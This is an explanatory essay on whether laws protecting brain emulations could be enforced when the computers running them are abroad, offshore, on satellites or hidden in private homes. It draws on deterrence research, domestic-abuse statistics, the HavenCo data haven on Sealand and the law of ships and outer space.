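# Enforcing protections for emulated minds across borders and on hidden computers

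## What would be protected, and where it could be hidden

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Writers also use the terms "whole brain emulation" and "mind uploading", and some call the resulting mind an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no law protects a person who exists as software. Philosophers and others have begun to ask what such a law should contain, and a few have asked whether anyone could enforce it when the computer is abroad, in a private home or behind encryption. Direct evidence on enforcement cannot exist yet, so the closest evidence is how police and courts have dealt with other things that people hide on computers and move across borders, above all child sexual abuse images and laundered money.

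### Scan files and runs

Emulation is a stricter term than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain behind it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore a simulation,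 and a law about emulations would not cover it.

Making an emulation would take three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons while the brain is alive. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, and tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings. The slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods nobody could scan a living person's whole brain without killing them.

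This process would produce a scan file, the stored data from which someone can start the emulation. The file does nothing until someone runs it. A run is one execution of the emulation on a computer. Several runs can start from the same file, at the same moment or decades apart, and each would begin with the same memories and then diverge. Any suffering would happen during a run, but the file matters because a thief who has it can start more runs without further access to the person it came from. If police stop a run, all copies of the file still exist.

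The file for an emulated mind might be fairly easy to carry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes at one byte per synaptic connection, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. This is probably too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the human brain and leave open how much molecular detail a faithful emulation needs. The raw microscope images would take up 2 zettabytes or more at a resolution of 10 nanometres, some twenty million times the 100-terabyte estimate, but someone hiding an emulation would not need them once the model was finished.

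### The law to be enforced

Suppose a legislature treats a human brain emulation as someone who can be wronged, an emulated person, and forbids anyone to copy, run or torment an emulated person without consent. A prohibited run is then any run that lacks consent or is used for abuse. The person whose brain was emulated may never have agreed to the emulation, or may have agreed to one run but not to a thousand. The emulated person may also change their mind after waking up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a ban on simulating any living person without consent, and also a right to leave certain conditions permanently. That right would mean that nobody may reload a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded.

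Under the assumed law, two runs of the same scan file could be identical as software, yet one could be lawful and the other a crime, depending on the record of consent or on what the operator does to the emulated person. An image of child abuse, by contrast, is illegal for almost anyone to hold, and an investigator who sees it knows what it is.

Philosophers dispute whether an emulation would be conscious, since consciousness may depend on the brain's biology. Enforcement becomes a question only if a legislature decides that emulations would be conscious, or that the risk that they are is too great to ignore.

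### How far the research has come

Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece imaged in such detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked just 104 when the data were first released. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take something like 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Recording is further behind than mapping. No method has yet captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every cell in a human brain will probably never be possible. A human emulation would therefore have to infer what neurons do from how they look and connect, which is an unsolved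 problem. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. However, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely thanks to AI.

In 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest result. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The fly walks using controllers that had already learned to imitate walking flies. The model therefore falls short of an emulation in the strict sense.

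A stronger result came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one female fly and used it, without any training, to control a simulated body. The simulated fly got around obstacles to reach 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. The wiring alone therefore accounts for a surprising amount of behaviour, but not all of it. When the network was tested without the body, only seven of fifteen pathways with a known function passed tests that the team had fixed in advance. Some of the failures came from things that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as electrical synapses and background activity.

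Human-scale brain simulations also exist, but they could easily be mistaken for emulations of particular people. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model takes its large-scale structure from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve a synapse, and the program generates the individual connections by rule, so the model contains nobody's memories. Stanford scientists have announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model that would learn from data they plan to collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its feasibility. If the twin works by learning to predict recordings, it would be closer to a record of a person than to the person. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) sets a twenty-year horizon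 for a functional twin of the whole human brain, but that date is more a research target than a forecast and should not be given much weight.

### Who has asked about enforcement

People have worried about deliberate cruelty to emulated minds, as distinct from accidental harm, since at least 2011, when the subject came up in an online discussion. The participant who opened it had been reading about the worst behaviour in gaming and was struck by how many people want to make others miserable, apparently for its own sake. Some people also enjoy tormenting the characters in The Sims, a computer game about simulated households. The participant thought this did no moral harm but took it as a sign of what people like to do, and found it hard to imagine a world where uploading was easy and security was good enough to stop anyone from torturing a copy. The replies ranged from ordinary policing to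 an all-powerful AI that would supervise every computer.

In a later forum post, which drew no replies, the author asks how governments could enforce a ban on abusing digital minds on private computers. The author expects economic growth to give private citizens a great deal of computing hardware and wide freedom over what they run on it, and thinks some will use it for abuse unless something stops them. Full prevention seems to require intensive monitoring, and the author asks how that would work in detail and whether it could avoid destroying privacy or concentrating power. One objection is that people can already torture animals in secret, so digital minds pose no special danger. The author answers that an operator could make a digital mind suffer more intensely than any animal can, and perhaps for much longer. The author also argues against leaving the problem to later generations, because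 institutions might by then have settled into a form that rules out a good solution.

MacAskill and Moorhouse found the same neglect. They expect that digital people, a term they use for both AI systems and emulations, will have no legally protected rights by default, and they write that "almost nobody has tried thinking through what such protections could look like". The protections they suggest include a right against torture, especially torture as a means of blackmail, and the option to be turned off. They say little about enforcement, but they think rules on the welfare of AI systems would probably need international agreement, because countries that ignored the rules would otherwise gain an advantage. They list as an open question whether a country must hand over a rogue AI agent that has crossed its border.

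The most detailed treatment is *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), by the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski. It starts from the definition that one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. An emulated person fits this definition about as completely as anyone could, because whoever has access to the computer can erase or change her. Chomanski also quotes Sandberg's warning of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". An emulated adult might never outgrow this dependence, as small children outgrow a similar dependence on adults.

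Chomanski argues that whether it is wrong to create such a person depends on what other people will do with their power over her. It would be unobjectionable in a world of perfectly just people and plainly wrong in a world of sadists. The real world lies in between, so the answer depends on its institutions. He rejects leaving the creation of emulations unregulated. He also rejects a complete ban, partly because it could push the work into black markets. That leaves licensing the makers, monitoring them and punishing abuse, but he is pessimistic about all three. Interest groups could capture the licensing body, and inspectors and officials are no better morally than the people they inspect. Several studies of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations also found no effect on children's wellbeing.

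Chomanski prefers to protect emulated people through competition. They would earn money and pay rival protection agencies, or choose their citizenship freely, which would give companies and states a selfish reason to treat them well. This might suit an emulated person with a job and a line to the outside world, but it is hard to see how it would help someone whose captor controls every message in and out, and that person needs the law most. In a footnote, Chomanski argues that every system of protection would face the problem of secrecy, and that emulation would require so many staff and resources that a secret laboratory would be difficult to hide. He adds that the agencies might also find one by its energy use. His argument is plausible for a team that scans and models a brain from scratch, but much less so for somebody who has obtained a finished scan file and needs only a computer.

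### Four hiding places

Four cases cover most of the places that computer could be. They differ mainly in who, besides the operator, could know about or stop a prohibited run.

The operator might rent machines from a commercial cloud provider, a large company that sells computing power from its data centres. Such a company knows who pays the bill, keeps records, and has offices and assets that a court can reach. It may know little about what its customers compute, particularly if they encrypt it.

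An offshore host also has paying customers, but it has chosen its host state (the state where the computers are) because other countries' laws are hard to enforce there. People call such a place a data haven. The host may advertise that it ignores complaints, but it still needs electricity, network connections and a way to collect fees, and it relies on others for most of these.

A private server is a computer that its user owns and controls, with no hosting company involved. It could be in someone's spare room, within easy reach of the police. Officers with a warrant could switch it off, but they would first need a reason to request the warrant. That reason could come only from the operator, the operator's friends, or traces of the machine in network traffic or electricity use. Whether a private server could run a human emulation depends on how much computing power that takes. CerebroSim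 needed 18,432 nodes of a national supercomputer.

The last case is a facility that a state runs or shields from outsiders, such as a military laboratory, an interrogation centre, or a company with friends in government. Secrecy may hardly matter here. Foreign investigators might know the address and the names of the staff but be unable to act, because the only police with the right to enter take orders from the people responsible.

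An operator can also combine hiding places. The scan file might be on a private server in one country while the emulation runs in a rented data centre in another and the operator lives in a third.

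## What it would mean to enforce a ban

Enforcing a ban can mean preventing a prohibited run from starting, stopping one in progress, punishing the operator, or deterring other people from trying the same thing. Whether a state has enforced its ban depends on which of these the ban was meant to achieve. Suppose police get a tip about a server in somebody's spare room, seize it, and find that it has been running a stolen scan file for a year. The operator goes to prison. The state has stopped the run and punished the operator, but it did not prevent the run, and we cannot know from this case alone whether it deterred anyone else.

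Each aim requires different powers. To punish someone, a state needs a suspect within reach and evidence that will stand up in court. To stop a run, it needs access to the machine, or at least its power supply, and it may never learn who the operator was. To prevent a run, it has to control what a run depends on, such as the scan file or the hardware, before anyone has done anything wrong.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2003) considers when the state should prevent harmful acts and when it should punish them. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, a fence works better than a fine. But prevention can be far too expensive, so the state fines bad drivers rather than putting a police officer in every car. Shavell adds that the state should intervene later when it knows little about which acts are harmful, because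 the harm is the best evidence. For emulations, these considerations conflict. Operators may be very hard to catch, which favours prevention. Yet a lawful run and a prohibited one can use the same software, so an official who looks only at the program would not know which to block.

### Certainty and severity

The standard model of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit a crime if they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with their time. The expected value of the crime to the offender is

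EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gains (pleasure included), f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. Raising either p or f makes the crime less attractive. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the two matters. If tormenting an emulated person is worth $1,000 to such an operator and one operator in a hundred gets caught, the punishment has to be as bad as losing $100,000. If one in a million gets caught, it has to be as bad as losing a billion dollars, and no court has a punishment of that size for an ordinary person.

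Police, courts and prisons cost money, so Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted" rather than how to eliminate crime. He answers that a society should minimise the sum of the harm from crime, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. Since catching offenders is expensive, a state might be tempted to catch very few and punish them severely. Becker thinks this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

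The evidence is against that bargain. Becker himself cited data from US states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. But crime rates also influence how states punish, and those early studies could not separate cause from effect. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, relies on better studies. Florida's penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but offending shows no clear drop at that age. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, but the harm of the added prison years probably far exceeded the benefit. In an experiment on unpaid fines, however, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more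 than anything that happens afterwards. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), an official US summary, states this even more strongly, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so is not independent support.

Most of this research concerns street crime. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages people from attempting it, and much less by solving past crimes. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. Patrols outside a house would presumably do little to stop a program running inside. Severe punishment seems unlikely to make up for a low chance of detection, so a ban would deter operators only if they thought they might get caught.

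### The pessimist's argument

Many people who have thought about the question believe that operators would almost never get caught. One participant in an online discussion of uploading wrote that abuse would be impossible to detect from outside unless somebody checked every computation that anyone ran. The reasons are scattered over several such discussions. Put together, they make an argument like this:

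1. Copying a scan file costs almost nothing, so once one copy has escaped, nobody can be sure of getting them all back.
2. One privately owned machine is enough to run it, so the operator needs no staff and no hosting company.
3. The victim cannot report the crime, because the operator controls every message in and out.
4. Nothing else has to leave the machine. An operator who torments someone for private satisfaction has nothing to sell or publish.
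5. Therefore police will almost never find out about a prohibited run, and the law will neither stop such runs nor deter them.

Any file is easy to copy, but this only becomes a problem after a first copy gets out. The section on guarding brain scans covers whether custodians could prevent that.

Recent supercomputer simulations suggest that the claim about one machine is false for today's hardware, but it might well become true. The section on compute monitoring covers how much computing a human emulation would need and whether outsiders could notice it.

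The objection that the victim may be unable to report the crime is harder to answer. Shavell explains that much law enforcement relies on victims, who can often identify the person who harmed them and have reasons to come forward. When they can't, the state has to find offenders itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum design standards under which any sentient digital mind must be able to express its interests freely and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. A reputable company could build in these abilities and a way to contact the authorities, but someone with a stolen scan file would leave them out. Shavell also favours rewarding informers, especially inside organisations. That might work against a company with a hundred employees, but a person working alone has no colleagues who could report them.

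Only a perfectly disciplined operator would let nothing leave the machine. Real operators buy hardware, use electricity, and may want an audience or paying customers. The record of how police have found concealed servers is the best test of how long such discipline lasts. If the operator rents a machine, a hosting company is involved, and whether it can detect the emulation depends on what it can see of encrypted computation.

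Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to detection. A state that could never find a hidden run might still prevent one by keeping scan files from people who would misuse them. The argument also depends on detection being the main obstacle to enforcement. For a laboratory under government protection, the main obstacles are more likely to be jurisdiction, evidence and political pressure, which the next few sections discuss.

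### What ninety days would mean

Research on deterrence usually ranks speed of punishment between certainty and severity, as NSI (2024) does in a review of the literature, though Nagin points out that researchers have studied speed far less than the other two. For an emulated person, speed matters for a more direct reason. An emulation need not run at the pace of a living brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman treat the subjective length of an experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of the computation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. The subjective time in an undiscovered crime is therefore

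number of runs × speed × time until discovery.

Suppose an operator starts 10 runs at 100 times normal speed, each emulating one person, and police find them after 90 days. Together, the emulated people have experienced 10 × 100 × 90 = 90,000 days of captivity, or about 246 years. Each has been a captive for almost 25 years. If the police found them in half the time, the total would still be about 123 years. To keep it under one year, the police would have to find the machine within about nine hours of the start.

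These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a human emulation could run. Ten captive copies treated differently would soon become ten different people, so each one's suffering would count separately even if the suffering of exact duplicates counts only once.

The same formula weakens the pessimist's case. Ten runs at 100 times normal speed take roughly a thousand times as much computing power as one run at normal speed. An operator whose machine can barely run one emulation in real time gets 90 days of subjective time out of 90 days, as an ordinary kidnapper would. The pessimist therefore can't easily assume both a single machine and 246 years of subjective time until one machine has a thousand times the computing power an emulation needs. Before then, the worst crimes would require the biggest installations, which ought to be the easiest to notice.

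Still, catching the offender afterwards would protect emulated people less than it protects anyone else. Rescuing a kidnapped woman ends her captivity, but when police rescue an emulated person, other copies of her may still be captive elsewhere, and anyone who has the scan file can run new ones. Prison keeps one operator away from computers but doesn't stop the people he shared the file with. The evidence is also easier to destroy. An operator who fears a raid could erase the victim, who may be the only witness, or replace her with a copy saved before the abuse began, who would truthfully say that nothing had happened to her.

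Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers", because people could otherwise be "helplessly and invisibly" created, imprisoned or murdered inside a computer. They propose something like child protection services. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which concerns chips used for AI, describes a narrower rule. On this view, the state should arguably monitor in advance only where the possible harm is so great that no later penalty would suffice, and should otherwise punish abuse after it occurs. A data centre that could run thousands of emulated minds at high speed might well meet that standard. States do not put cameras in every cellar to prevent kidnappings, so a home computer that could run only one mind slowly probably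 would not meet it.

### Remedies from the 2011 discussion

Participants in the 2011 online discussion of cruelty to emulations proposed several remedies. The most drastic was an AI that would become, in effect, the operating system of all the matter in the solar system. No program could run without its knowledge, so it would prevent prohibited runs without victims having to report them. It would also hold more power over everyone than any jailer has had, and the proposal depends on its being benevolent.

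Bostrom and Shulman describe a much more modest proposal. A digital inspector would get full access to a private computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that the owner could check what it does. Apart from whether this would protect privacy well enough to make inspection tolerable, it can work only if somebody knows that the computer exists and lets the inspector in. Bostrom and Shulman also note that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

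Another participant proposed an association whose members would deal only with one another, submit to random surprise inspections of their computing hardware, and expel anyone who mistreated an emulation. They would also use violence to keep outsiders from getting the technology. One critic replied that expulsion would hurt only if most of the people worth dealing with had joined. The critic also asked how inspectors would verify consent, since some people might choose to spend time in a harsh simulation. A third participant compared the idea to an association against domestic abuse that searched members' houses at random, and did not expect to see one any time soon. Somebody answered that government already is such an association. This is only partly true, because police need a reason to enter a house and the association's inspectors would not. Police would usually lack that reason when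 the victim cannot call for help.

One participant also suggested designing emulations so that they could not be copied, or so that they had enough control over their own experience that a captor could do nothing except delete them. The participant conceded that sadists might still obtain unprotected minds.

The same participant thought that this would be a crime like any other. A state that wants to keep the internet cannot abolish online gambling, so it settles for a permanent underworld and regular raids, confiscations and trials. This fits Becker's view that the sensible number of offences is rarely zero. The comparison also answers a more pessimistic argument from a later discussion, that every uploaded mind will fall into the hands of a sadist if it lives long enough. One reply was that the same would be true of people with bodies if they lived for ever. The relevant measure is the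 risk per year, and many societies have reduced the risk of kidnapping and enslavement from a serious danger to a remote one. Ordinary policing of this kind seems the most realistic of the remedies, but it depends on the police catching people often enough to worry the underworld, which the pessimist denies they would do.

### Abuse in private homes

States already ban some acts that happen mostly in private, and they tolerate not knowing about many of them. In the United States, a large survey asks people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not the police heard of them. BWJP's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Police Response to Domestic Violence* reports that police learned of 56% of nonfatal domestic violence cases from 2006 to 2015. The share varies a good deal from year to year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2023 NCVS* put it at 48%, and its *Key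 Findings from the 2024 NCVS* put it at somewhat over 60%. The Bureau also found that police learned of 73% of robberies in 2024, but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

Reporting a crime also often doesn't lead to punishment. In England and Wales, about 3.8 million people suffered domestic abuse in the year to March 2025, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *3.8 million people subject to domestic abuse in the last year* (2025). Police recorded 816,493 domestic abuse crimes and referred 76,393 cases to prosecutors, or about one referral for every eleven recorded crimes and one for every fifty victims. The second ratio is rough because one victim may suffer many crimes. The following year's estimate, in ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), was 4.7 million victims.

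So a ban can stay in force and help some victims even when punishment is far from certain. But these victims can usually phone for help, and they have relatives, doctors and neighbours who may notice something. They can also answer surveys, which is how researchers learn about cases the police miss. An emulated captive would appear in neither the police figures nor the surveys.

Cruelty to animals is a closer comparison, because the victim can never testify. Animals can't be interviewed in a survey, so nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. A case may surface because a neighbour hears something, a vet examines an injury, or the offender shows somebody a video. Abuse of an emulated person on a private server would make no noise and leave no injury to examine, so of these three, only the offender's video could reveal it.

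## Data havens and why the best-known one failed

A data haven is a place or network where other states' laws are hard to enforce. Someone who runs an emulation in a spare room depends on secrecy, but foreign police may know what is happening in a data haven and still be unable to stop it.

*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) traces the term "data haven" to the 1970s, when countries began to regulate databases of personal information and some companies moved theirs abroad to escape the rules. An association of German detective agencies, for instance, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Officials used the term as a reproach for countries that undercut other people's privacy. By the 1990s, programmers who distrusted governments had come to see data havens as an ideal.

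Data havens keep the law out in different ways. Some states lack the police or the extradition arrangements to act on a foreign complaint, which suits "bulletproof" hosting companies that promise to ignore complaints. Other states have capable police but deliberately protect secrecy, much as Switzerland did for bank accounts. A network can also be a haven without a friendly state's protection, if encryption hides what the data is and who put it there. The programmer Timothy May demonstrated the idea in 1993 with BlackNet, an anonymous market for information that governments would like to ban. Such a network could spread a scan file around the world, but running the file still requires a computer in a physical location.

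### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is an anti-aircraft platform from the Second World War, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 an English court acquitted him of firearms offences because the law did not apply that far out to sea. His supporters treated this as proof of independence, but the judge had ruled only that Parliament had not legislated for the platform, not that it couldn't. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, and no state has officially recognised Sealand.

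Two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where Hastings had a small data haven company. They were disappointed that Anguilla banned pornography and gambling and that a court there could close a company down. In 2000 they opened HavenCo on Sealand, where no such court existed.

HavenCo sold space for servers that no foreign court could search. It expected its typical customer to be a company protecting its records from subpoenas. But it banned spam, hacking and child pornography. Armed guards would defend the platform, and if they failed, the staff would switch off the machines and perhaps destroy them. HavenCo also hoped to keep customers' data encrypted even during processing, so that its own staff could not tell what the machines were doing. *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, a shorter piece by Grimmelmann in The Volokh Conspiracy,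 explains that the founders saw Sealand only as a temporary home, until encryption became universal and location stopped mattering.

HavenCo's founders thought revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but the company had only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. It kept visitors out of the server rooms in one of the platform's legs, supposedly for security, but really because the rooms were almost empty. The company that supplied the cable link to England went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 100-terabyte scan file would have taken almost two centuries to arrive, although a boat could have brought it on hard drives.

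Hosting with HavenCo also cost about ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. Gambling companies, its best market, had to set up a legal presence in a country before they could take payments there, and they usually then rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that sovereignty was worth little without banks and other commercial support.

The Bates family, HavenCo's hosts on Sealand, brought the data haven to an end. HavenCo could not make the large payments it had promised them, and an adviser to the family began to overrule Lackey on technical matters. In 2002 the family turned away a customer who wanted to stream films from legally purchased DVDs, because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey later complained that HavenCo worked under more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November he agreed to hand over control in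 return for a restructuring of the company's debts. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, kept personal computers he had left on the platform, and never paid the $220,000 they owed him. Roy's son Michael disputes this and says he too received almost nothing for a great deal of time and effort. HavenCo continued under much more conventional rules until its website went offline in 2008.

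### Too little law

Lackey could have sued, but a court would probably have had to decide whether Sealand was a sovereign state. He expected it to rule that Sealand was not, which would have destroyed HavenCo's only selling point. This problem is central to Grimmelmann's argument that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little". A hosting business needs someone to enforce its contracts and protect its property, including from the government. That requires independent judges and a society that expects rulers to obey them. Sealand had a handful of residents and a monarch with the final word on everything.

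Being beyond the law's reach can endanger people as well as businesses. In the summer of 1967 the pirate radio ship *Laissez Faire* sent a distress call because English and Dutch factions were fighting on board and one man was threatening murder. The British police, the rescue service and the defence ministry did nothing, on the grounds that the people on the ship had deliberately put themselves outside the law. An emulated person held on such a ship would be just as helpless, and would not have chosen to be there.

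Grimmelmann also argues that the people behind the data usually stay within reach of the courts. A company that keeps its records on Sealand still has offices and managers elsewhere. A court there can order the managers to produce the records and jail them if they refuse, as has happened to people who hid money in offshore trusts. IBM sued one former HavenCo customer, which sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers, and they settled in 2005. To be safe, owners would have to move offshore with their servers, and Sealand did not have room for many people.

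The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu instead think HavenCo failed because of governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann calls this incomplete rather than wrong, and the two explanations are fairly compatible. But HavenCo is a poor test of what a determined state can do, because no government ever seriously tried to close it, and the dot-com collapse did more to cut its connections than any state did.

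HavenCo also faced little demand. Grimmelmann thinks most potential customers were better off either obeying the law or ignoring it. The Tibetan government in exile, an early client, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough. Professional criminals could rent servers with stolen credit card numbers or hijack other people's computers, and ordinary copyright infringers were content with free file-sharing. HavenCo's failure is therefore good evidence that legal shelter is hard to sell, but weaker evidence that states can reach whatever they want.

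### States, ships and satellites

Sealand was about the weakest host imaginable. At the other extreme is Kinakuta, an oil-rich sultanate in Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*, which has a working administration and enough wealth to resist foreign pressure. The Volokh Conspiracy piece argues that if Kinakuta couldn't make a data haven work, no nation could. Real states have tried milder versions. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization complaint in 2005 about American discrimination against its online gambling companies. In 2010 Iceland set out to give journalists the strongest legal protection in the world. States like these can offer the courts that HavenCo lacked, but other countries can threaten their trade and banks, for example by blacklisting them.

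A state can become a haven unintentionally when its laws allow what other states prohibit. European countries ban hate speech that is legal on American servers, and the United States restricts online gambling that is legal on European ones. Havens for emulations seem most likely to arise this way. A legislature that believes software cannot suffer will never pass the assumed law protecting emulations, so operators could work openly in a country with honest judges and reliable electricity, without any of the weaknesses that ruined HavenCo.

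A ship on the high seas is under the law of its flag state, the country that registered it, as Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* explains. An owner can choose a country with lax rules and no other connection to the ship, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. Such a ship is in a stronger position than Sealand because it has the backing of a recognised state. It can also sail away, whereas the law of the sea gives coastal states control over artificial islands near their shores.

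But a ship needs fuel, spare parts and a crew, and it comes within reach of other countries' police whenever it enters a port. English courts have had criminal jurisdiction over foreign ships in the country's coastal waters since 1878. A flag state also gains little from such a ship except a registration fee, so many would probably agree if a powerful country asked for permission to board it and free an emulated captive.

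The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar rule for satellites. Its text, in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, but the state on whose registry a space object appears "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". The treaty also requires private companies in space to have a state's authorisation and continuing supervision. A prohibited run on a satellite in the American registry would come under American jurisdiction wherever the satellite was. Officers could not board the satellite to collect evidence, but they could order the company on the ground to shut it down.

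Some commentators think this is too simple. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls the arrangement a "jurisdictional mirage" because the treaty's drafters were thinking about weapons, not encrypted data. Atlantic Council's *Space Technology & Innovation* warns that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), in *In orbit*, disagree that there is a vacuum and expect several states to claim authority over the same satellite network, in addition to the state of registry. Competing claims would burden an honest company, but they would not give an operator looking for a haven a place that no law covers.

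The treaty leaves a gap, though, because it requires states to make their companies comply with it but doesn't restrict what those companies compute. A state that hadn't banned runs prohibited elsewhere could therefore register a satellite and fulfill its duty to supervise it while the runs continued, much like a country that offers ships a flag of convenience. The operator would still need a rocket, and the treaty makes a state that launches an object liable for damage it causes, even if someone else owns it. Launching states therefore have a reason to ask what they are carrying, though not necessarily what software is on board.

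So far there is little in orbit to regulate. D Young & Co's *Data in space* notes that no full-scale commercial data centre was operating in space as of 2026. A test satellite carried a single Nvidia H100 processor into orbit in November 2025, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. The start-up Starcloud trained a language model in space late that year, and Axiom Space launched its first dedicated data centre nodes in January 2026, as the Atlantic Council reports. SpaceX plans to use a system with 72 graphics processors for its Starmind satellites, due to launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, points to doubts about whether anyone can cool large data centres in space.

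The human-scale simulation CerebroSim needed thousands of supercomputer nodes. Those nodes and a satellite's computers are too different to compare exactly, but a single satellite is unlikely to be able to run a human emulation any time soon. For now, only a state or a large, conspicuous company could put a human emulation in orbit.

### A haven without customers

Most of HavenCo's troubles came from being a business. It needed customers, banks to handle their payments, and a reliable internet connection. Someone who torments an emulated person for private satisfaction needs none of these. Once they have the scan file, losing the connection does them no harm and might even help keep the crime secret.

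However, this operator has little use for a haven. Havens suit people who cannot hide what they do, such as casino owners who have to advertise. Lackey said of his customers that "they want a different set of laws they can comply with". A private abuser can break the law at home, where keeping a computer costs far less than on a platform in the North Sea. He remains within reach of the courts, as HavenCo's customers did, but no court can order him to hand over a machine it does not know about. The obstacle is then detection, and the history of Sealand has little bearing on that.

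A haven would be more useful to a company that wanted to exploit emulated people openly. It might run a thousand copies of a programmer who had agreed to only one, and sell their work abroad. Like HavenCo, the company would need paying customers and banks, and other states could act against both.

The hardest case is a rich operator who moves to the haven with his computers, because he is then as far out of reach as they are. He would still depend on his hosts, and if an official or one of his own guards stole the scan file, he might have no court to turn to. That risk could make a sensible person hesitate, but the theft would not help the emulated person, who would only pass from one captor to another.

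HavenCo planned to destroy its servers if it was attacked. Grimmelmann observes that this would have suited a government that only wanted the material offline. But if the servers held an emulated person, destroying them could kill the person the raid was meant to save.

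## Which state may prosecute

A state can pass a law about what people do abroad without having any right to send its police there. International lawyers call the power to make such laws prescriptive jurisdiction. The power to carry them out, for instance by arresting a suspect or seizing a computer, is enforcement jurisdiction. The classic ruling on the difference came after a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Turkey convicted the French officer of the watch, and France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that only French courts could try him. The court sided with Turkey, holding that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad but may not use their power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it.

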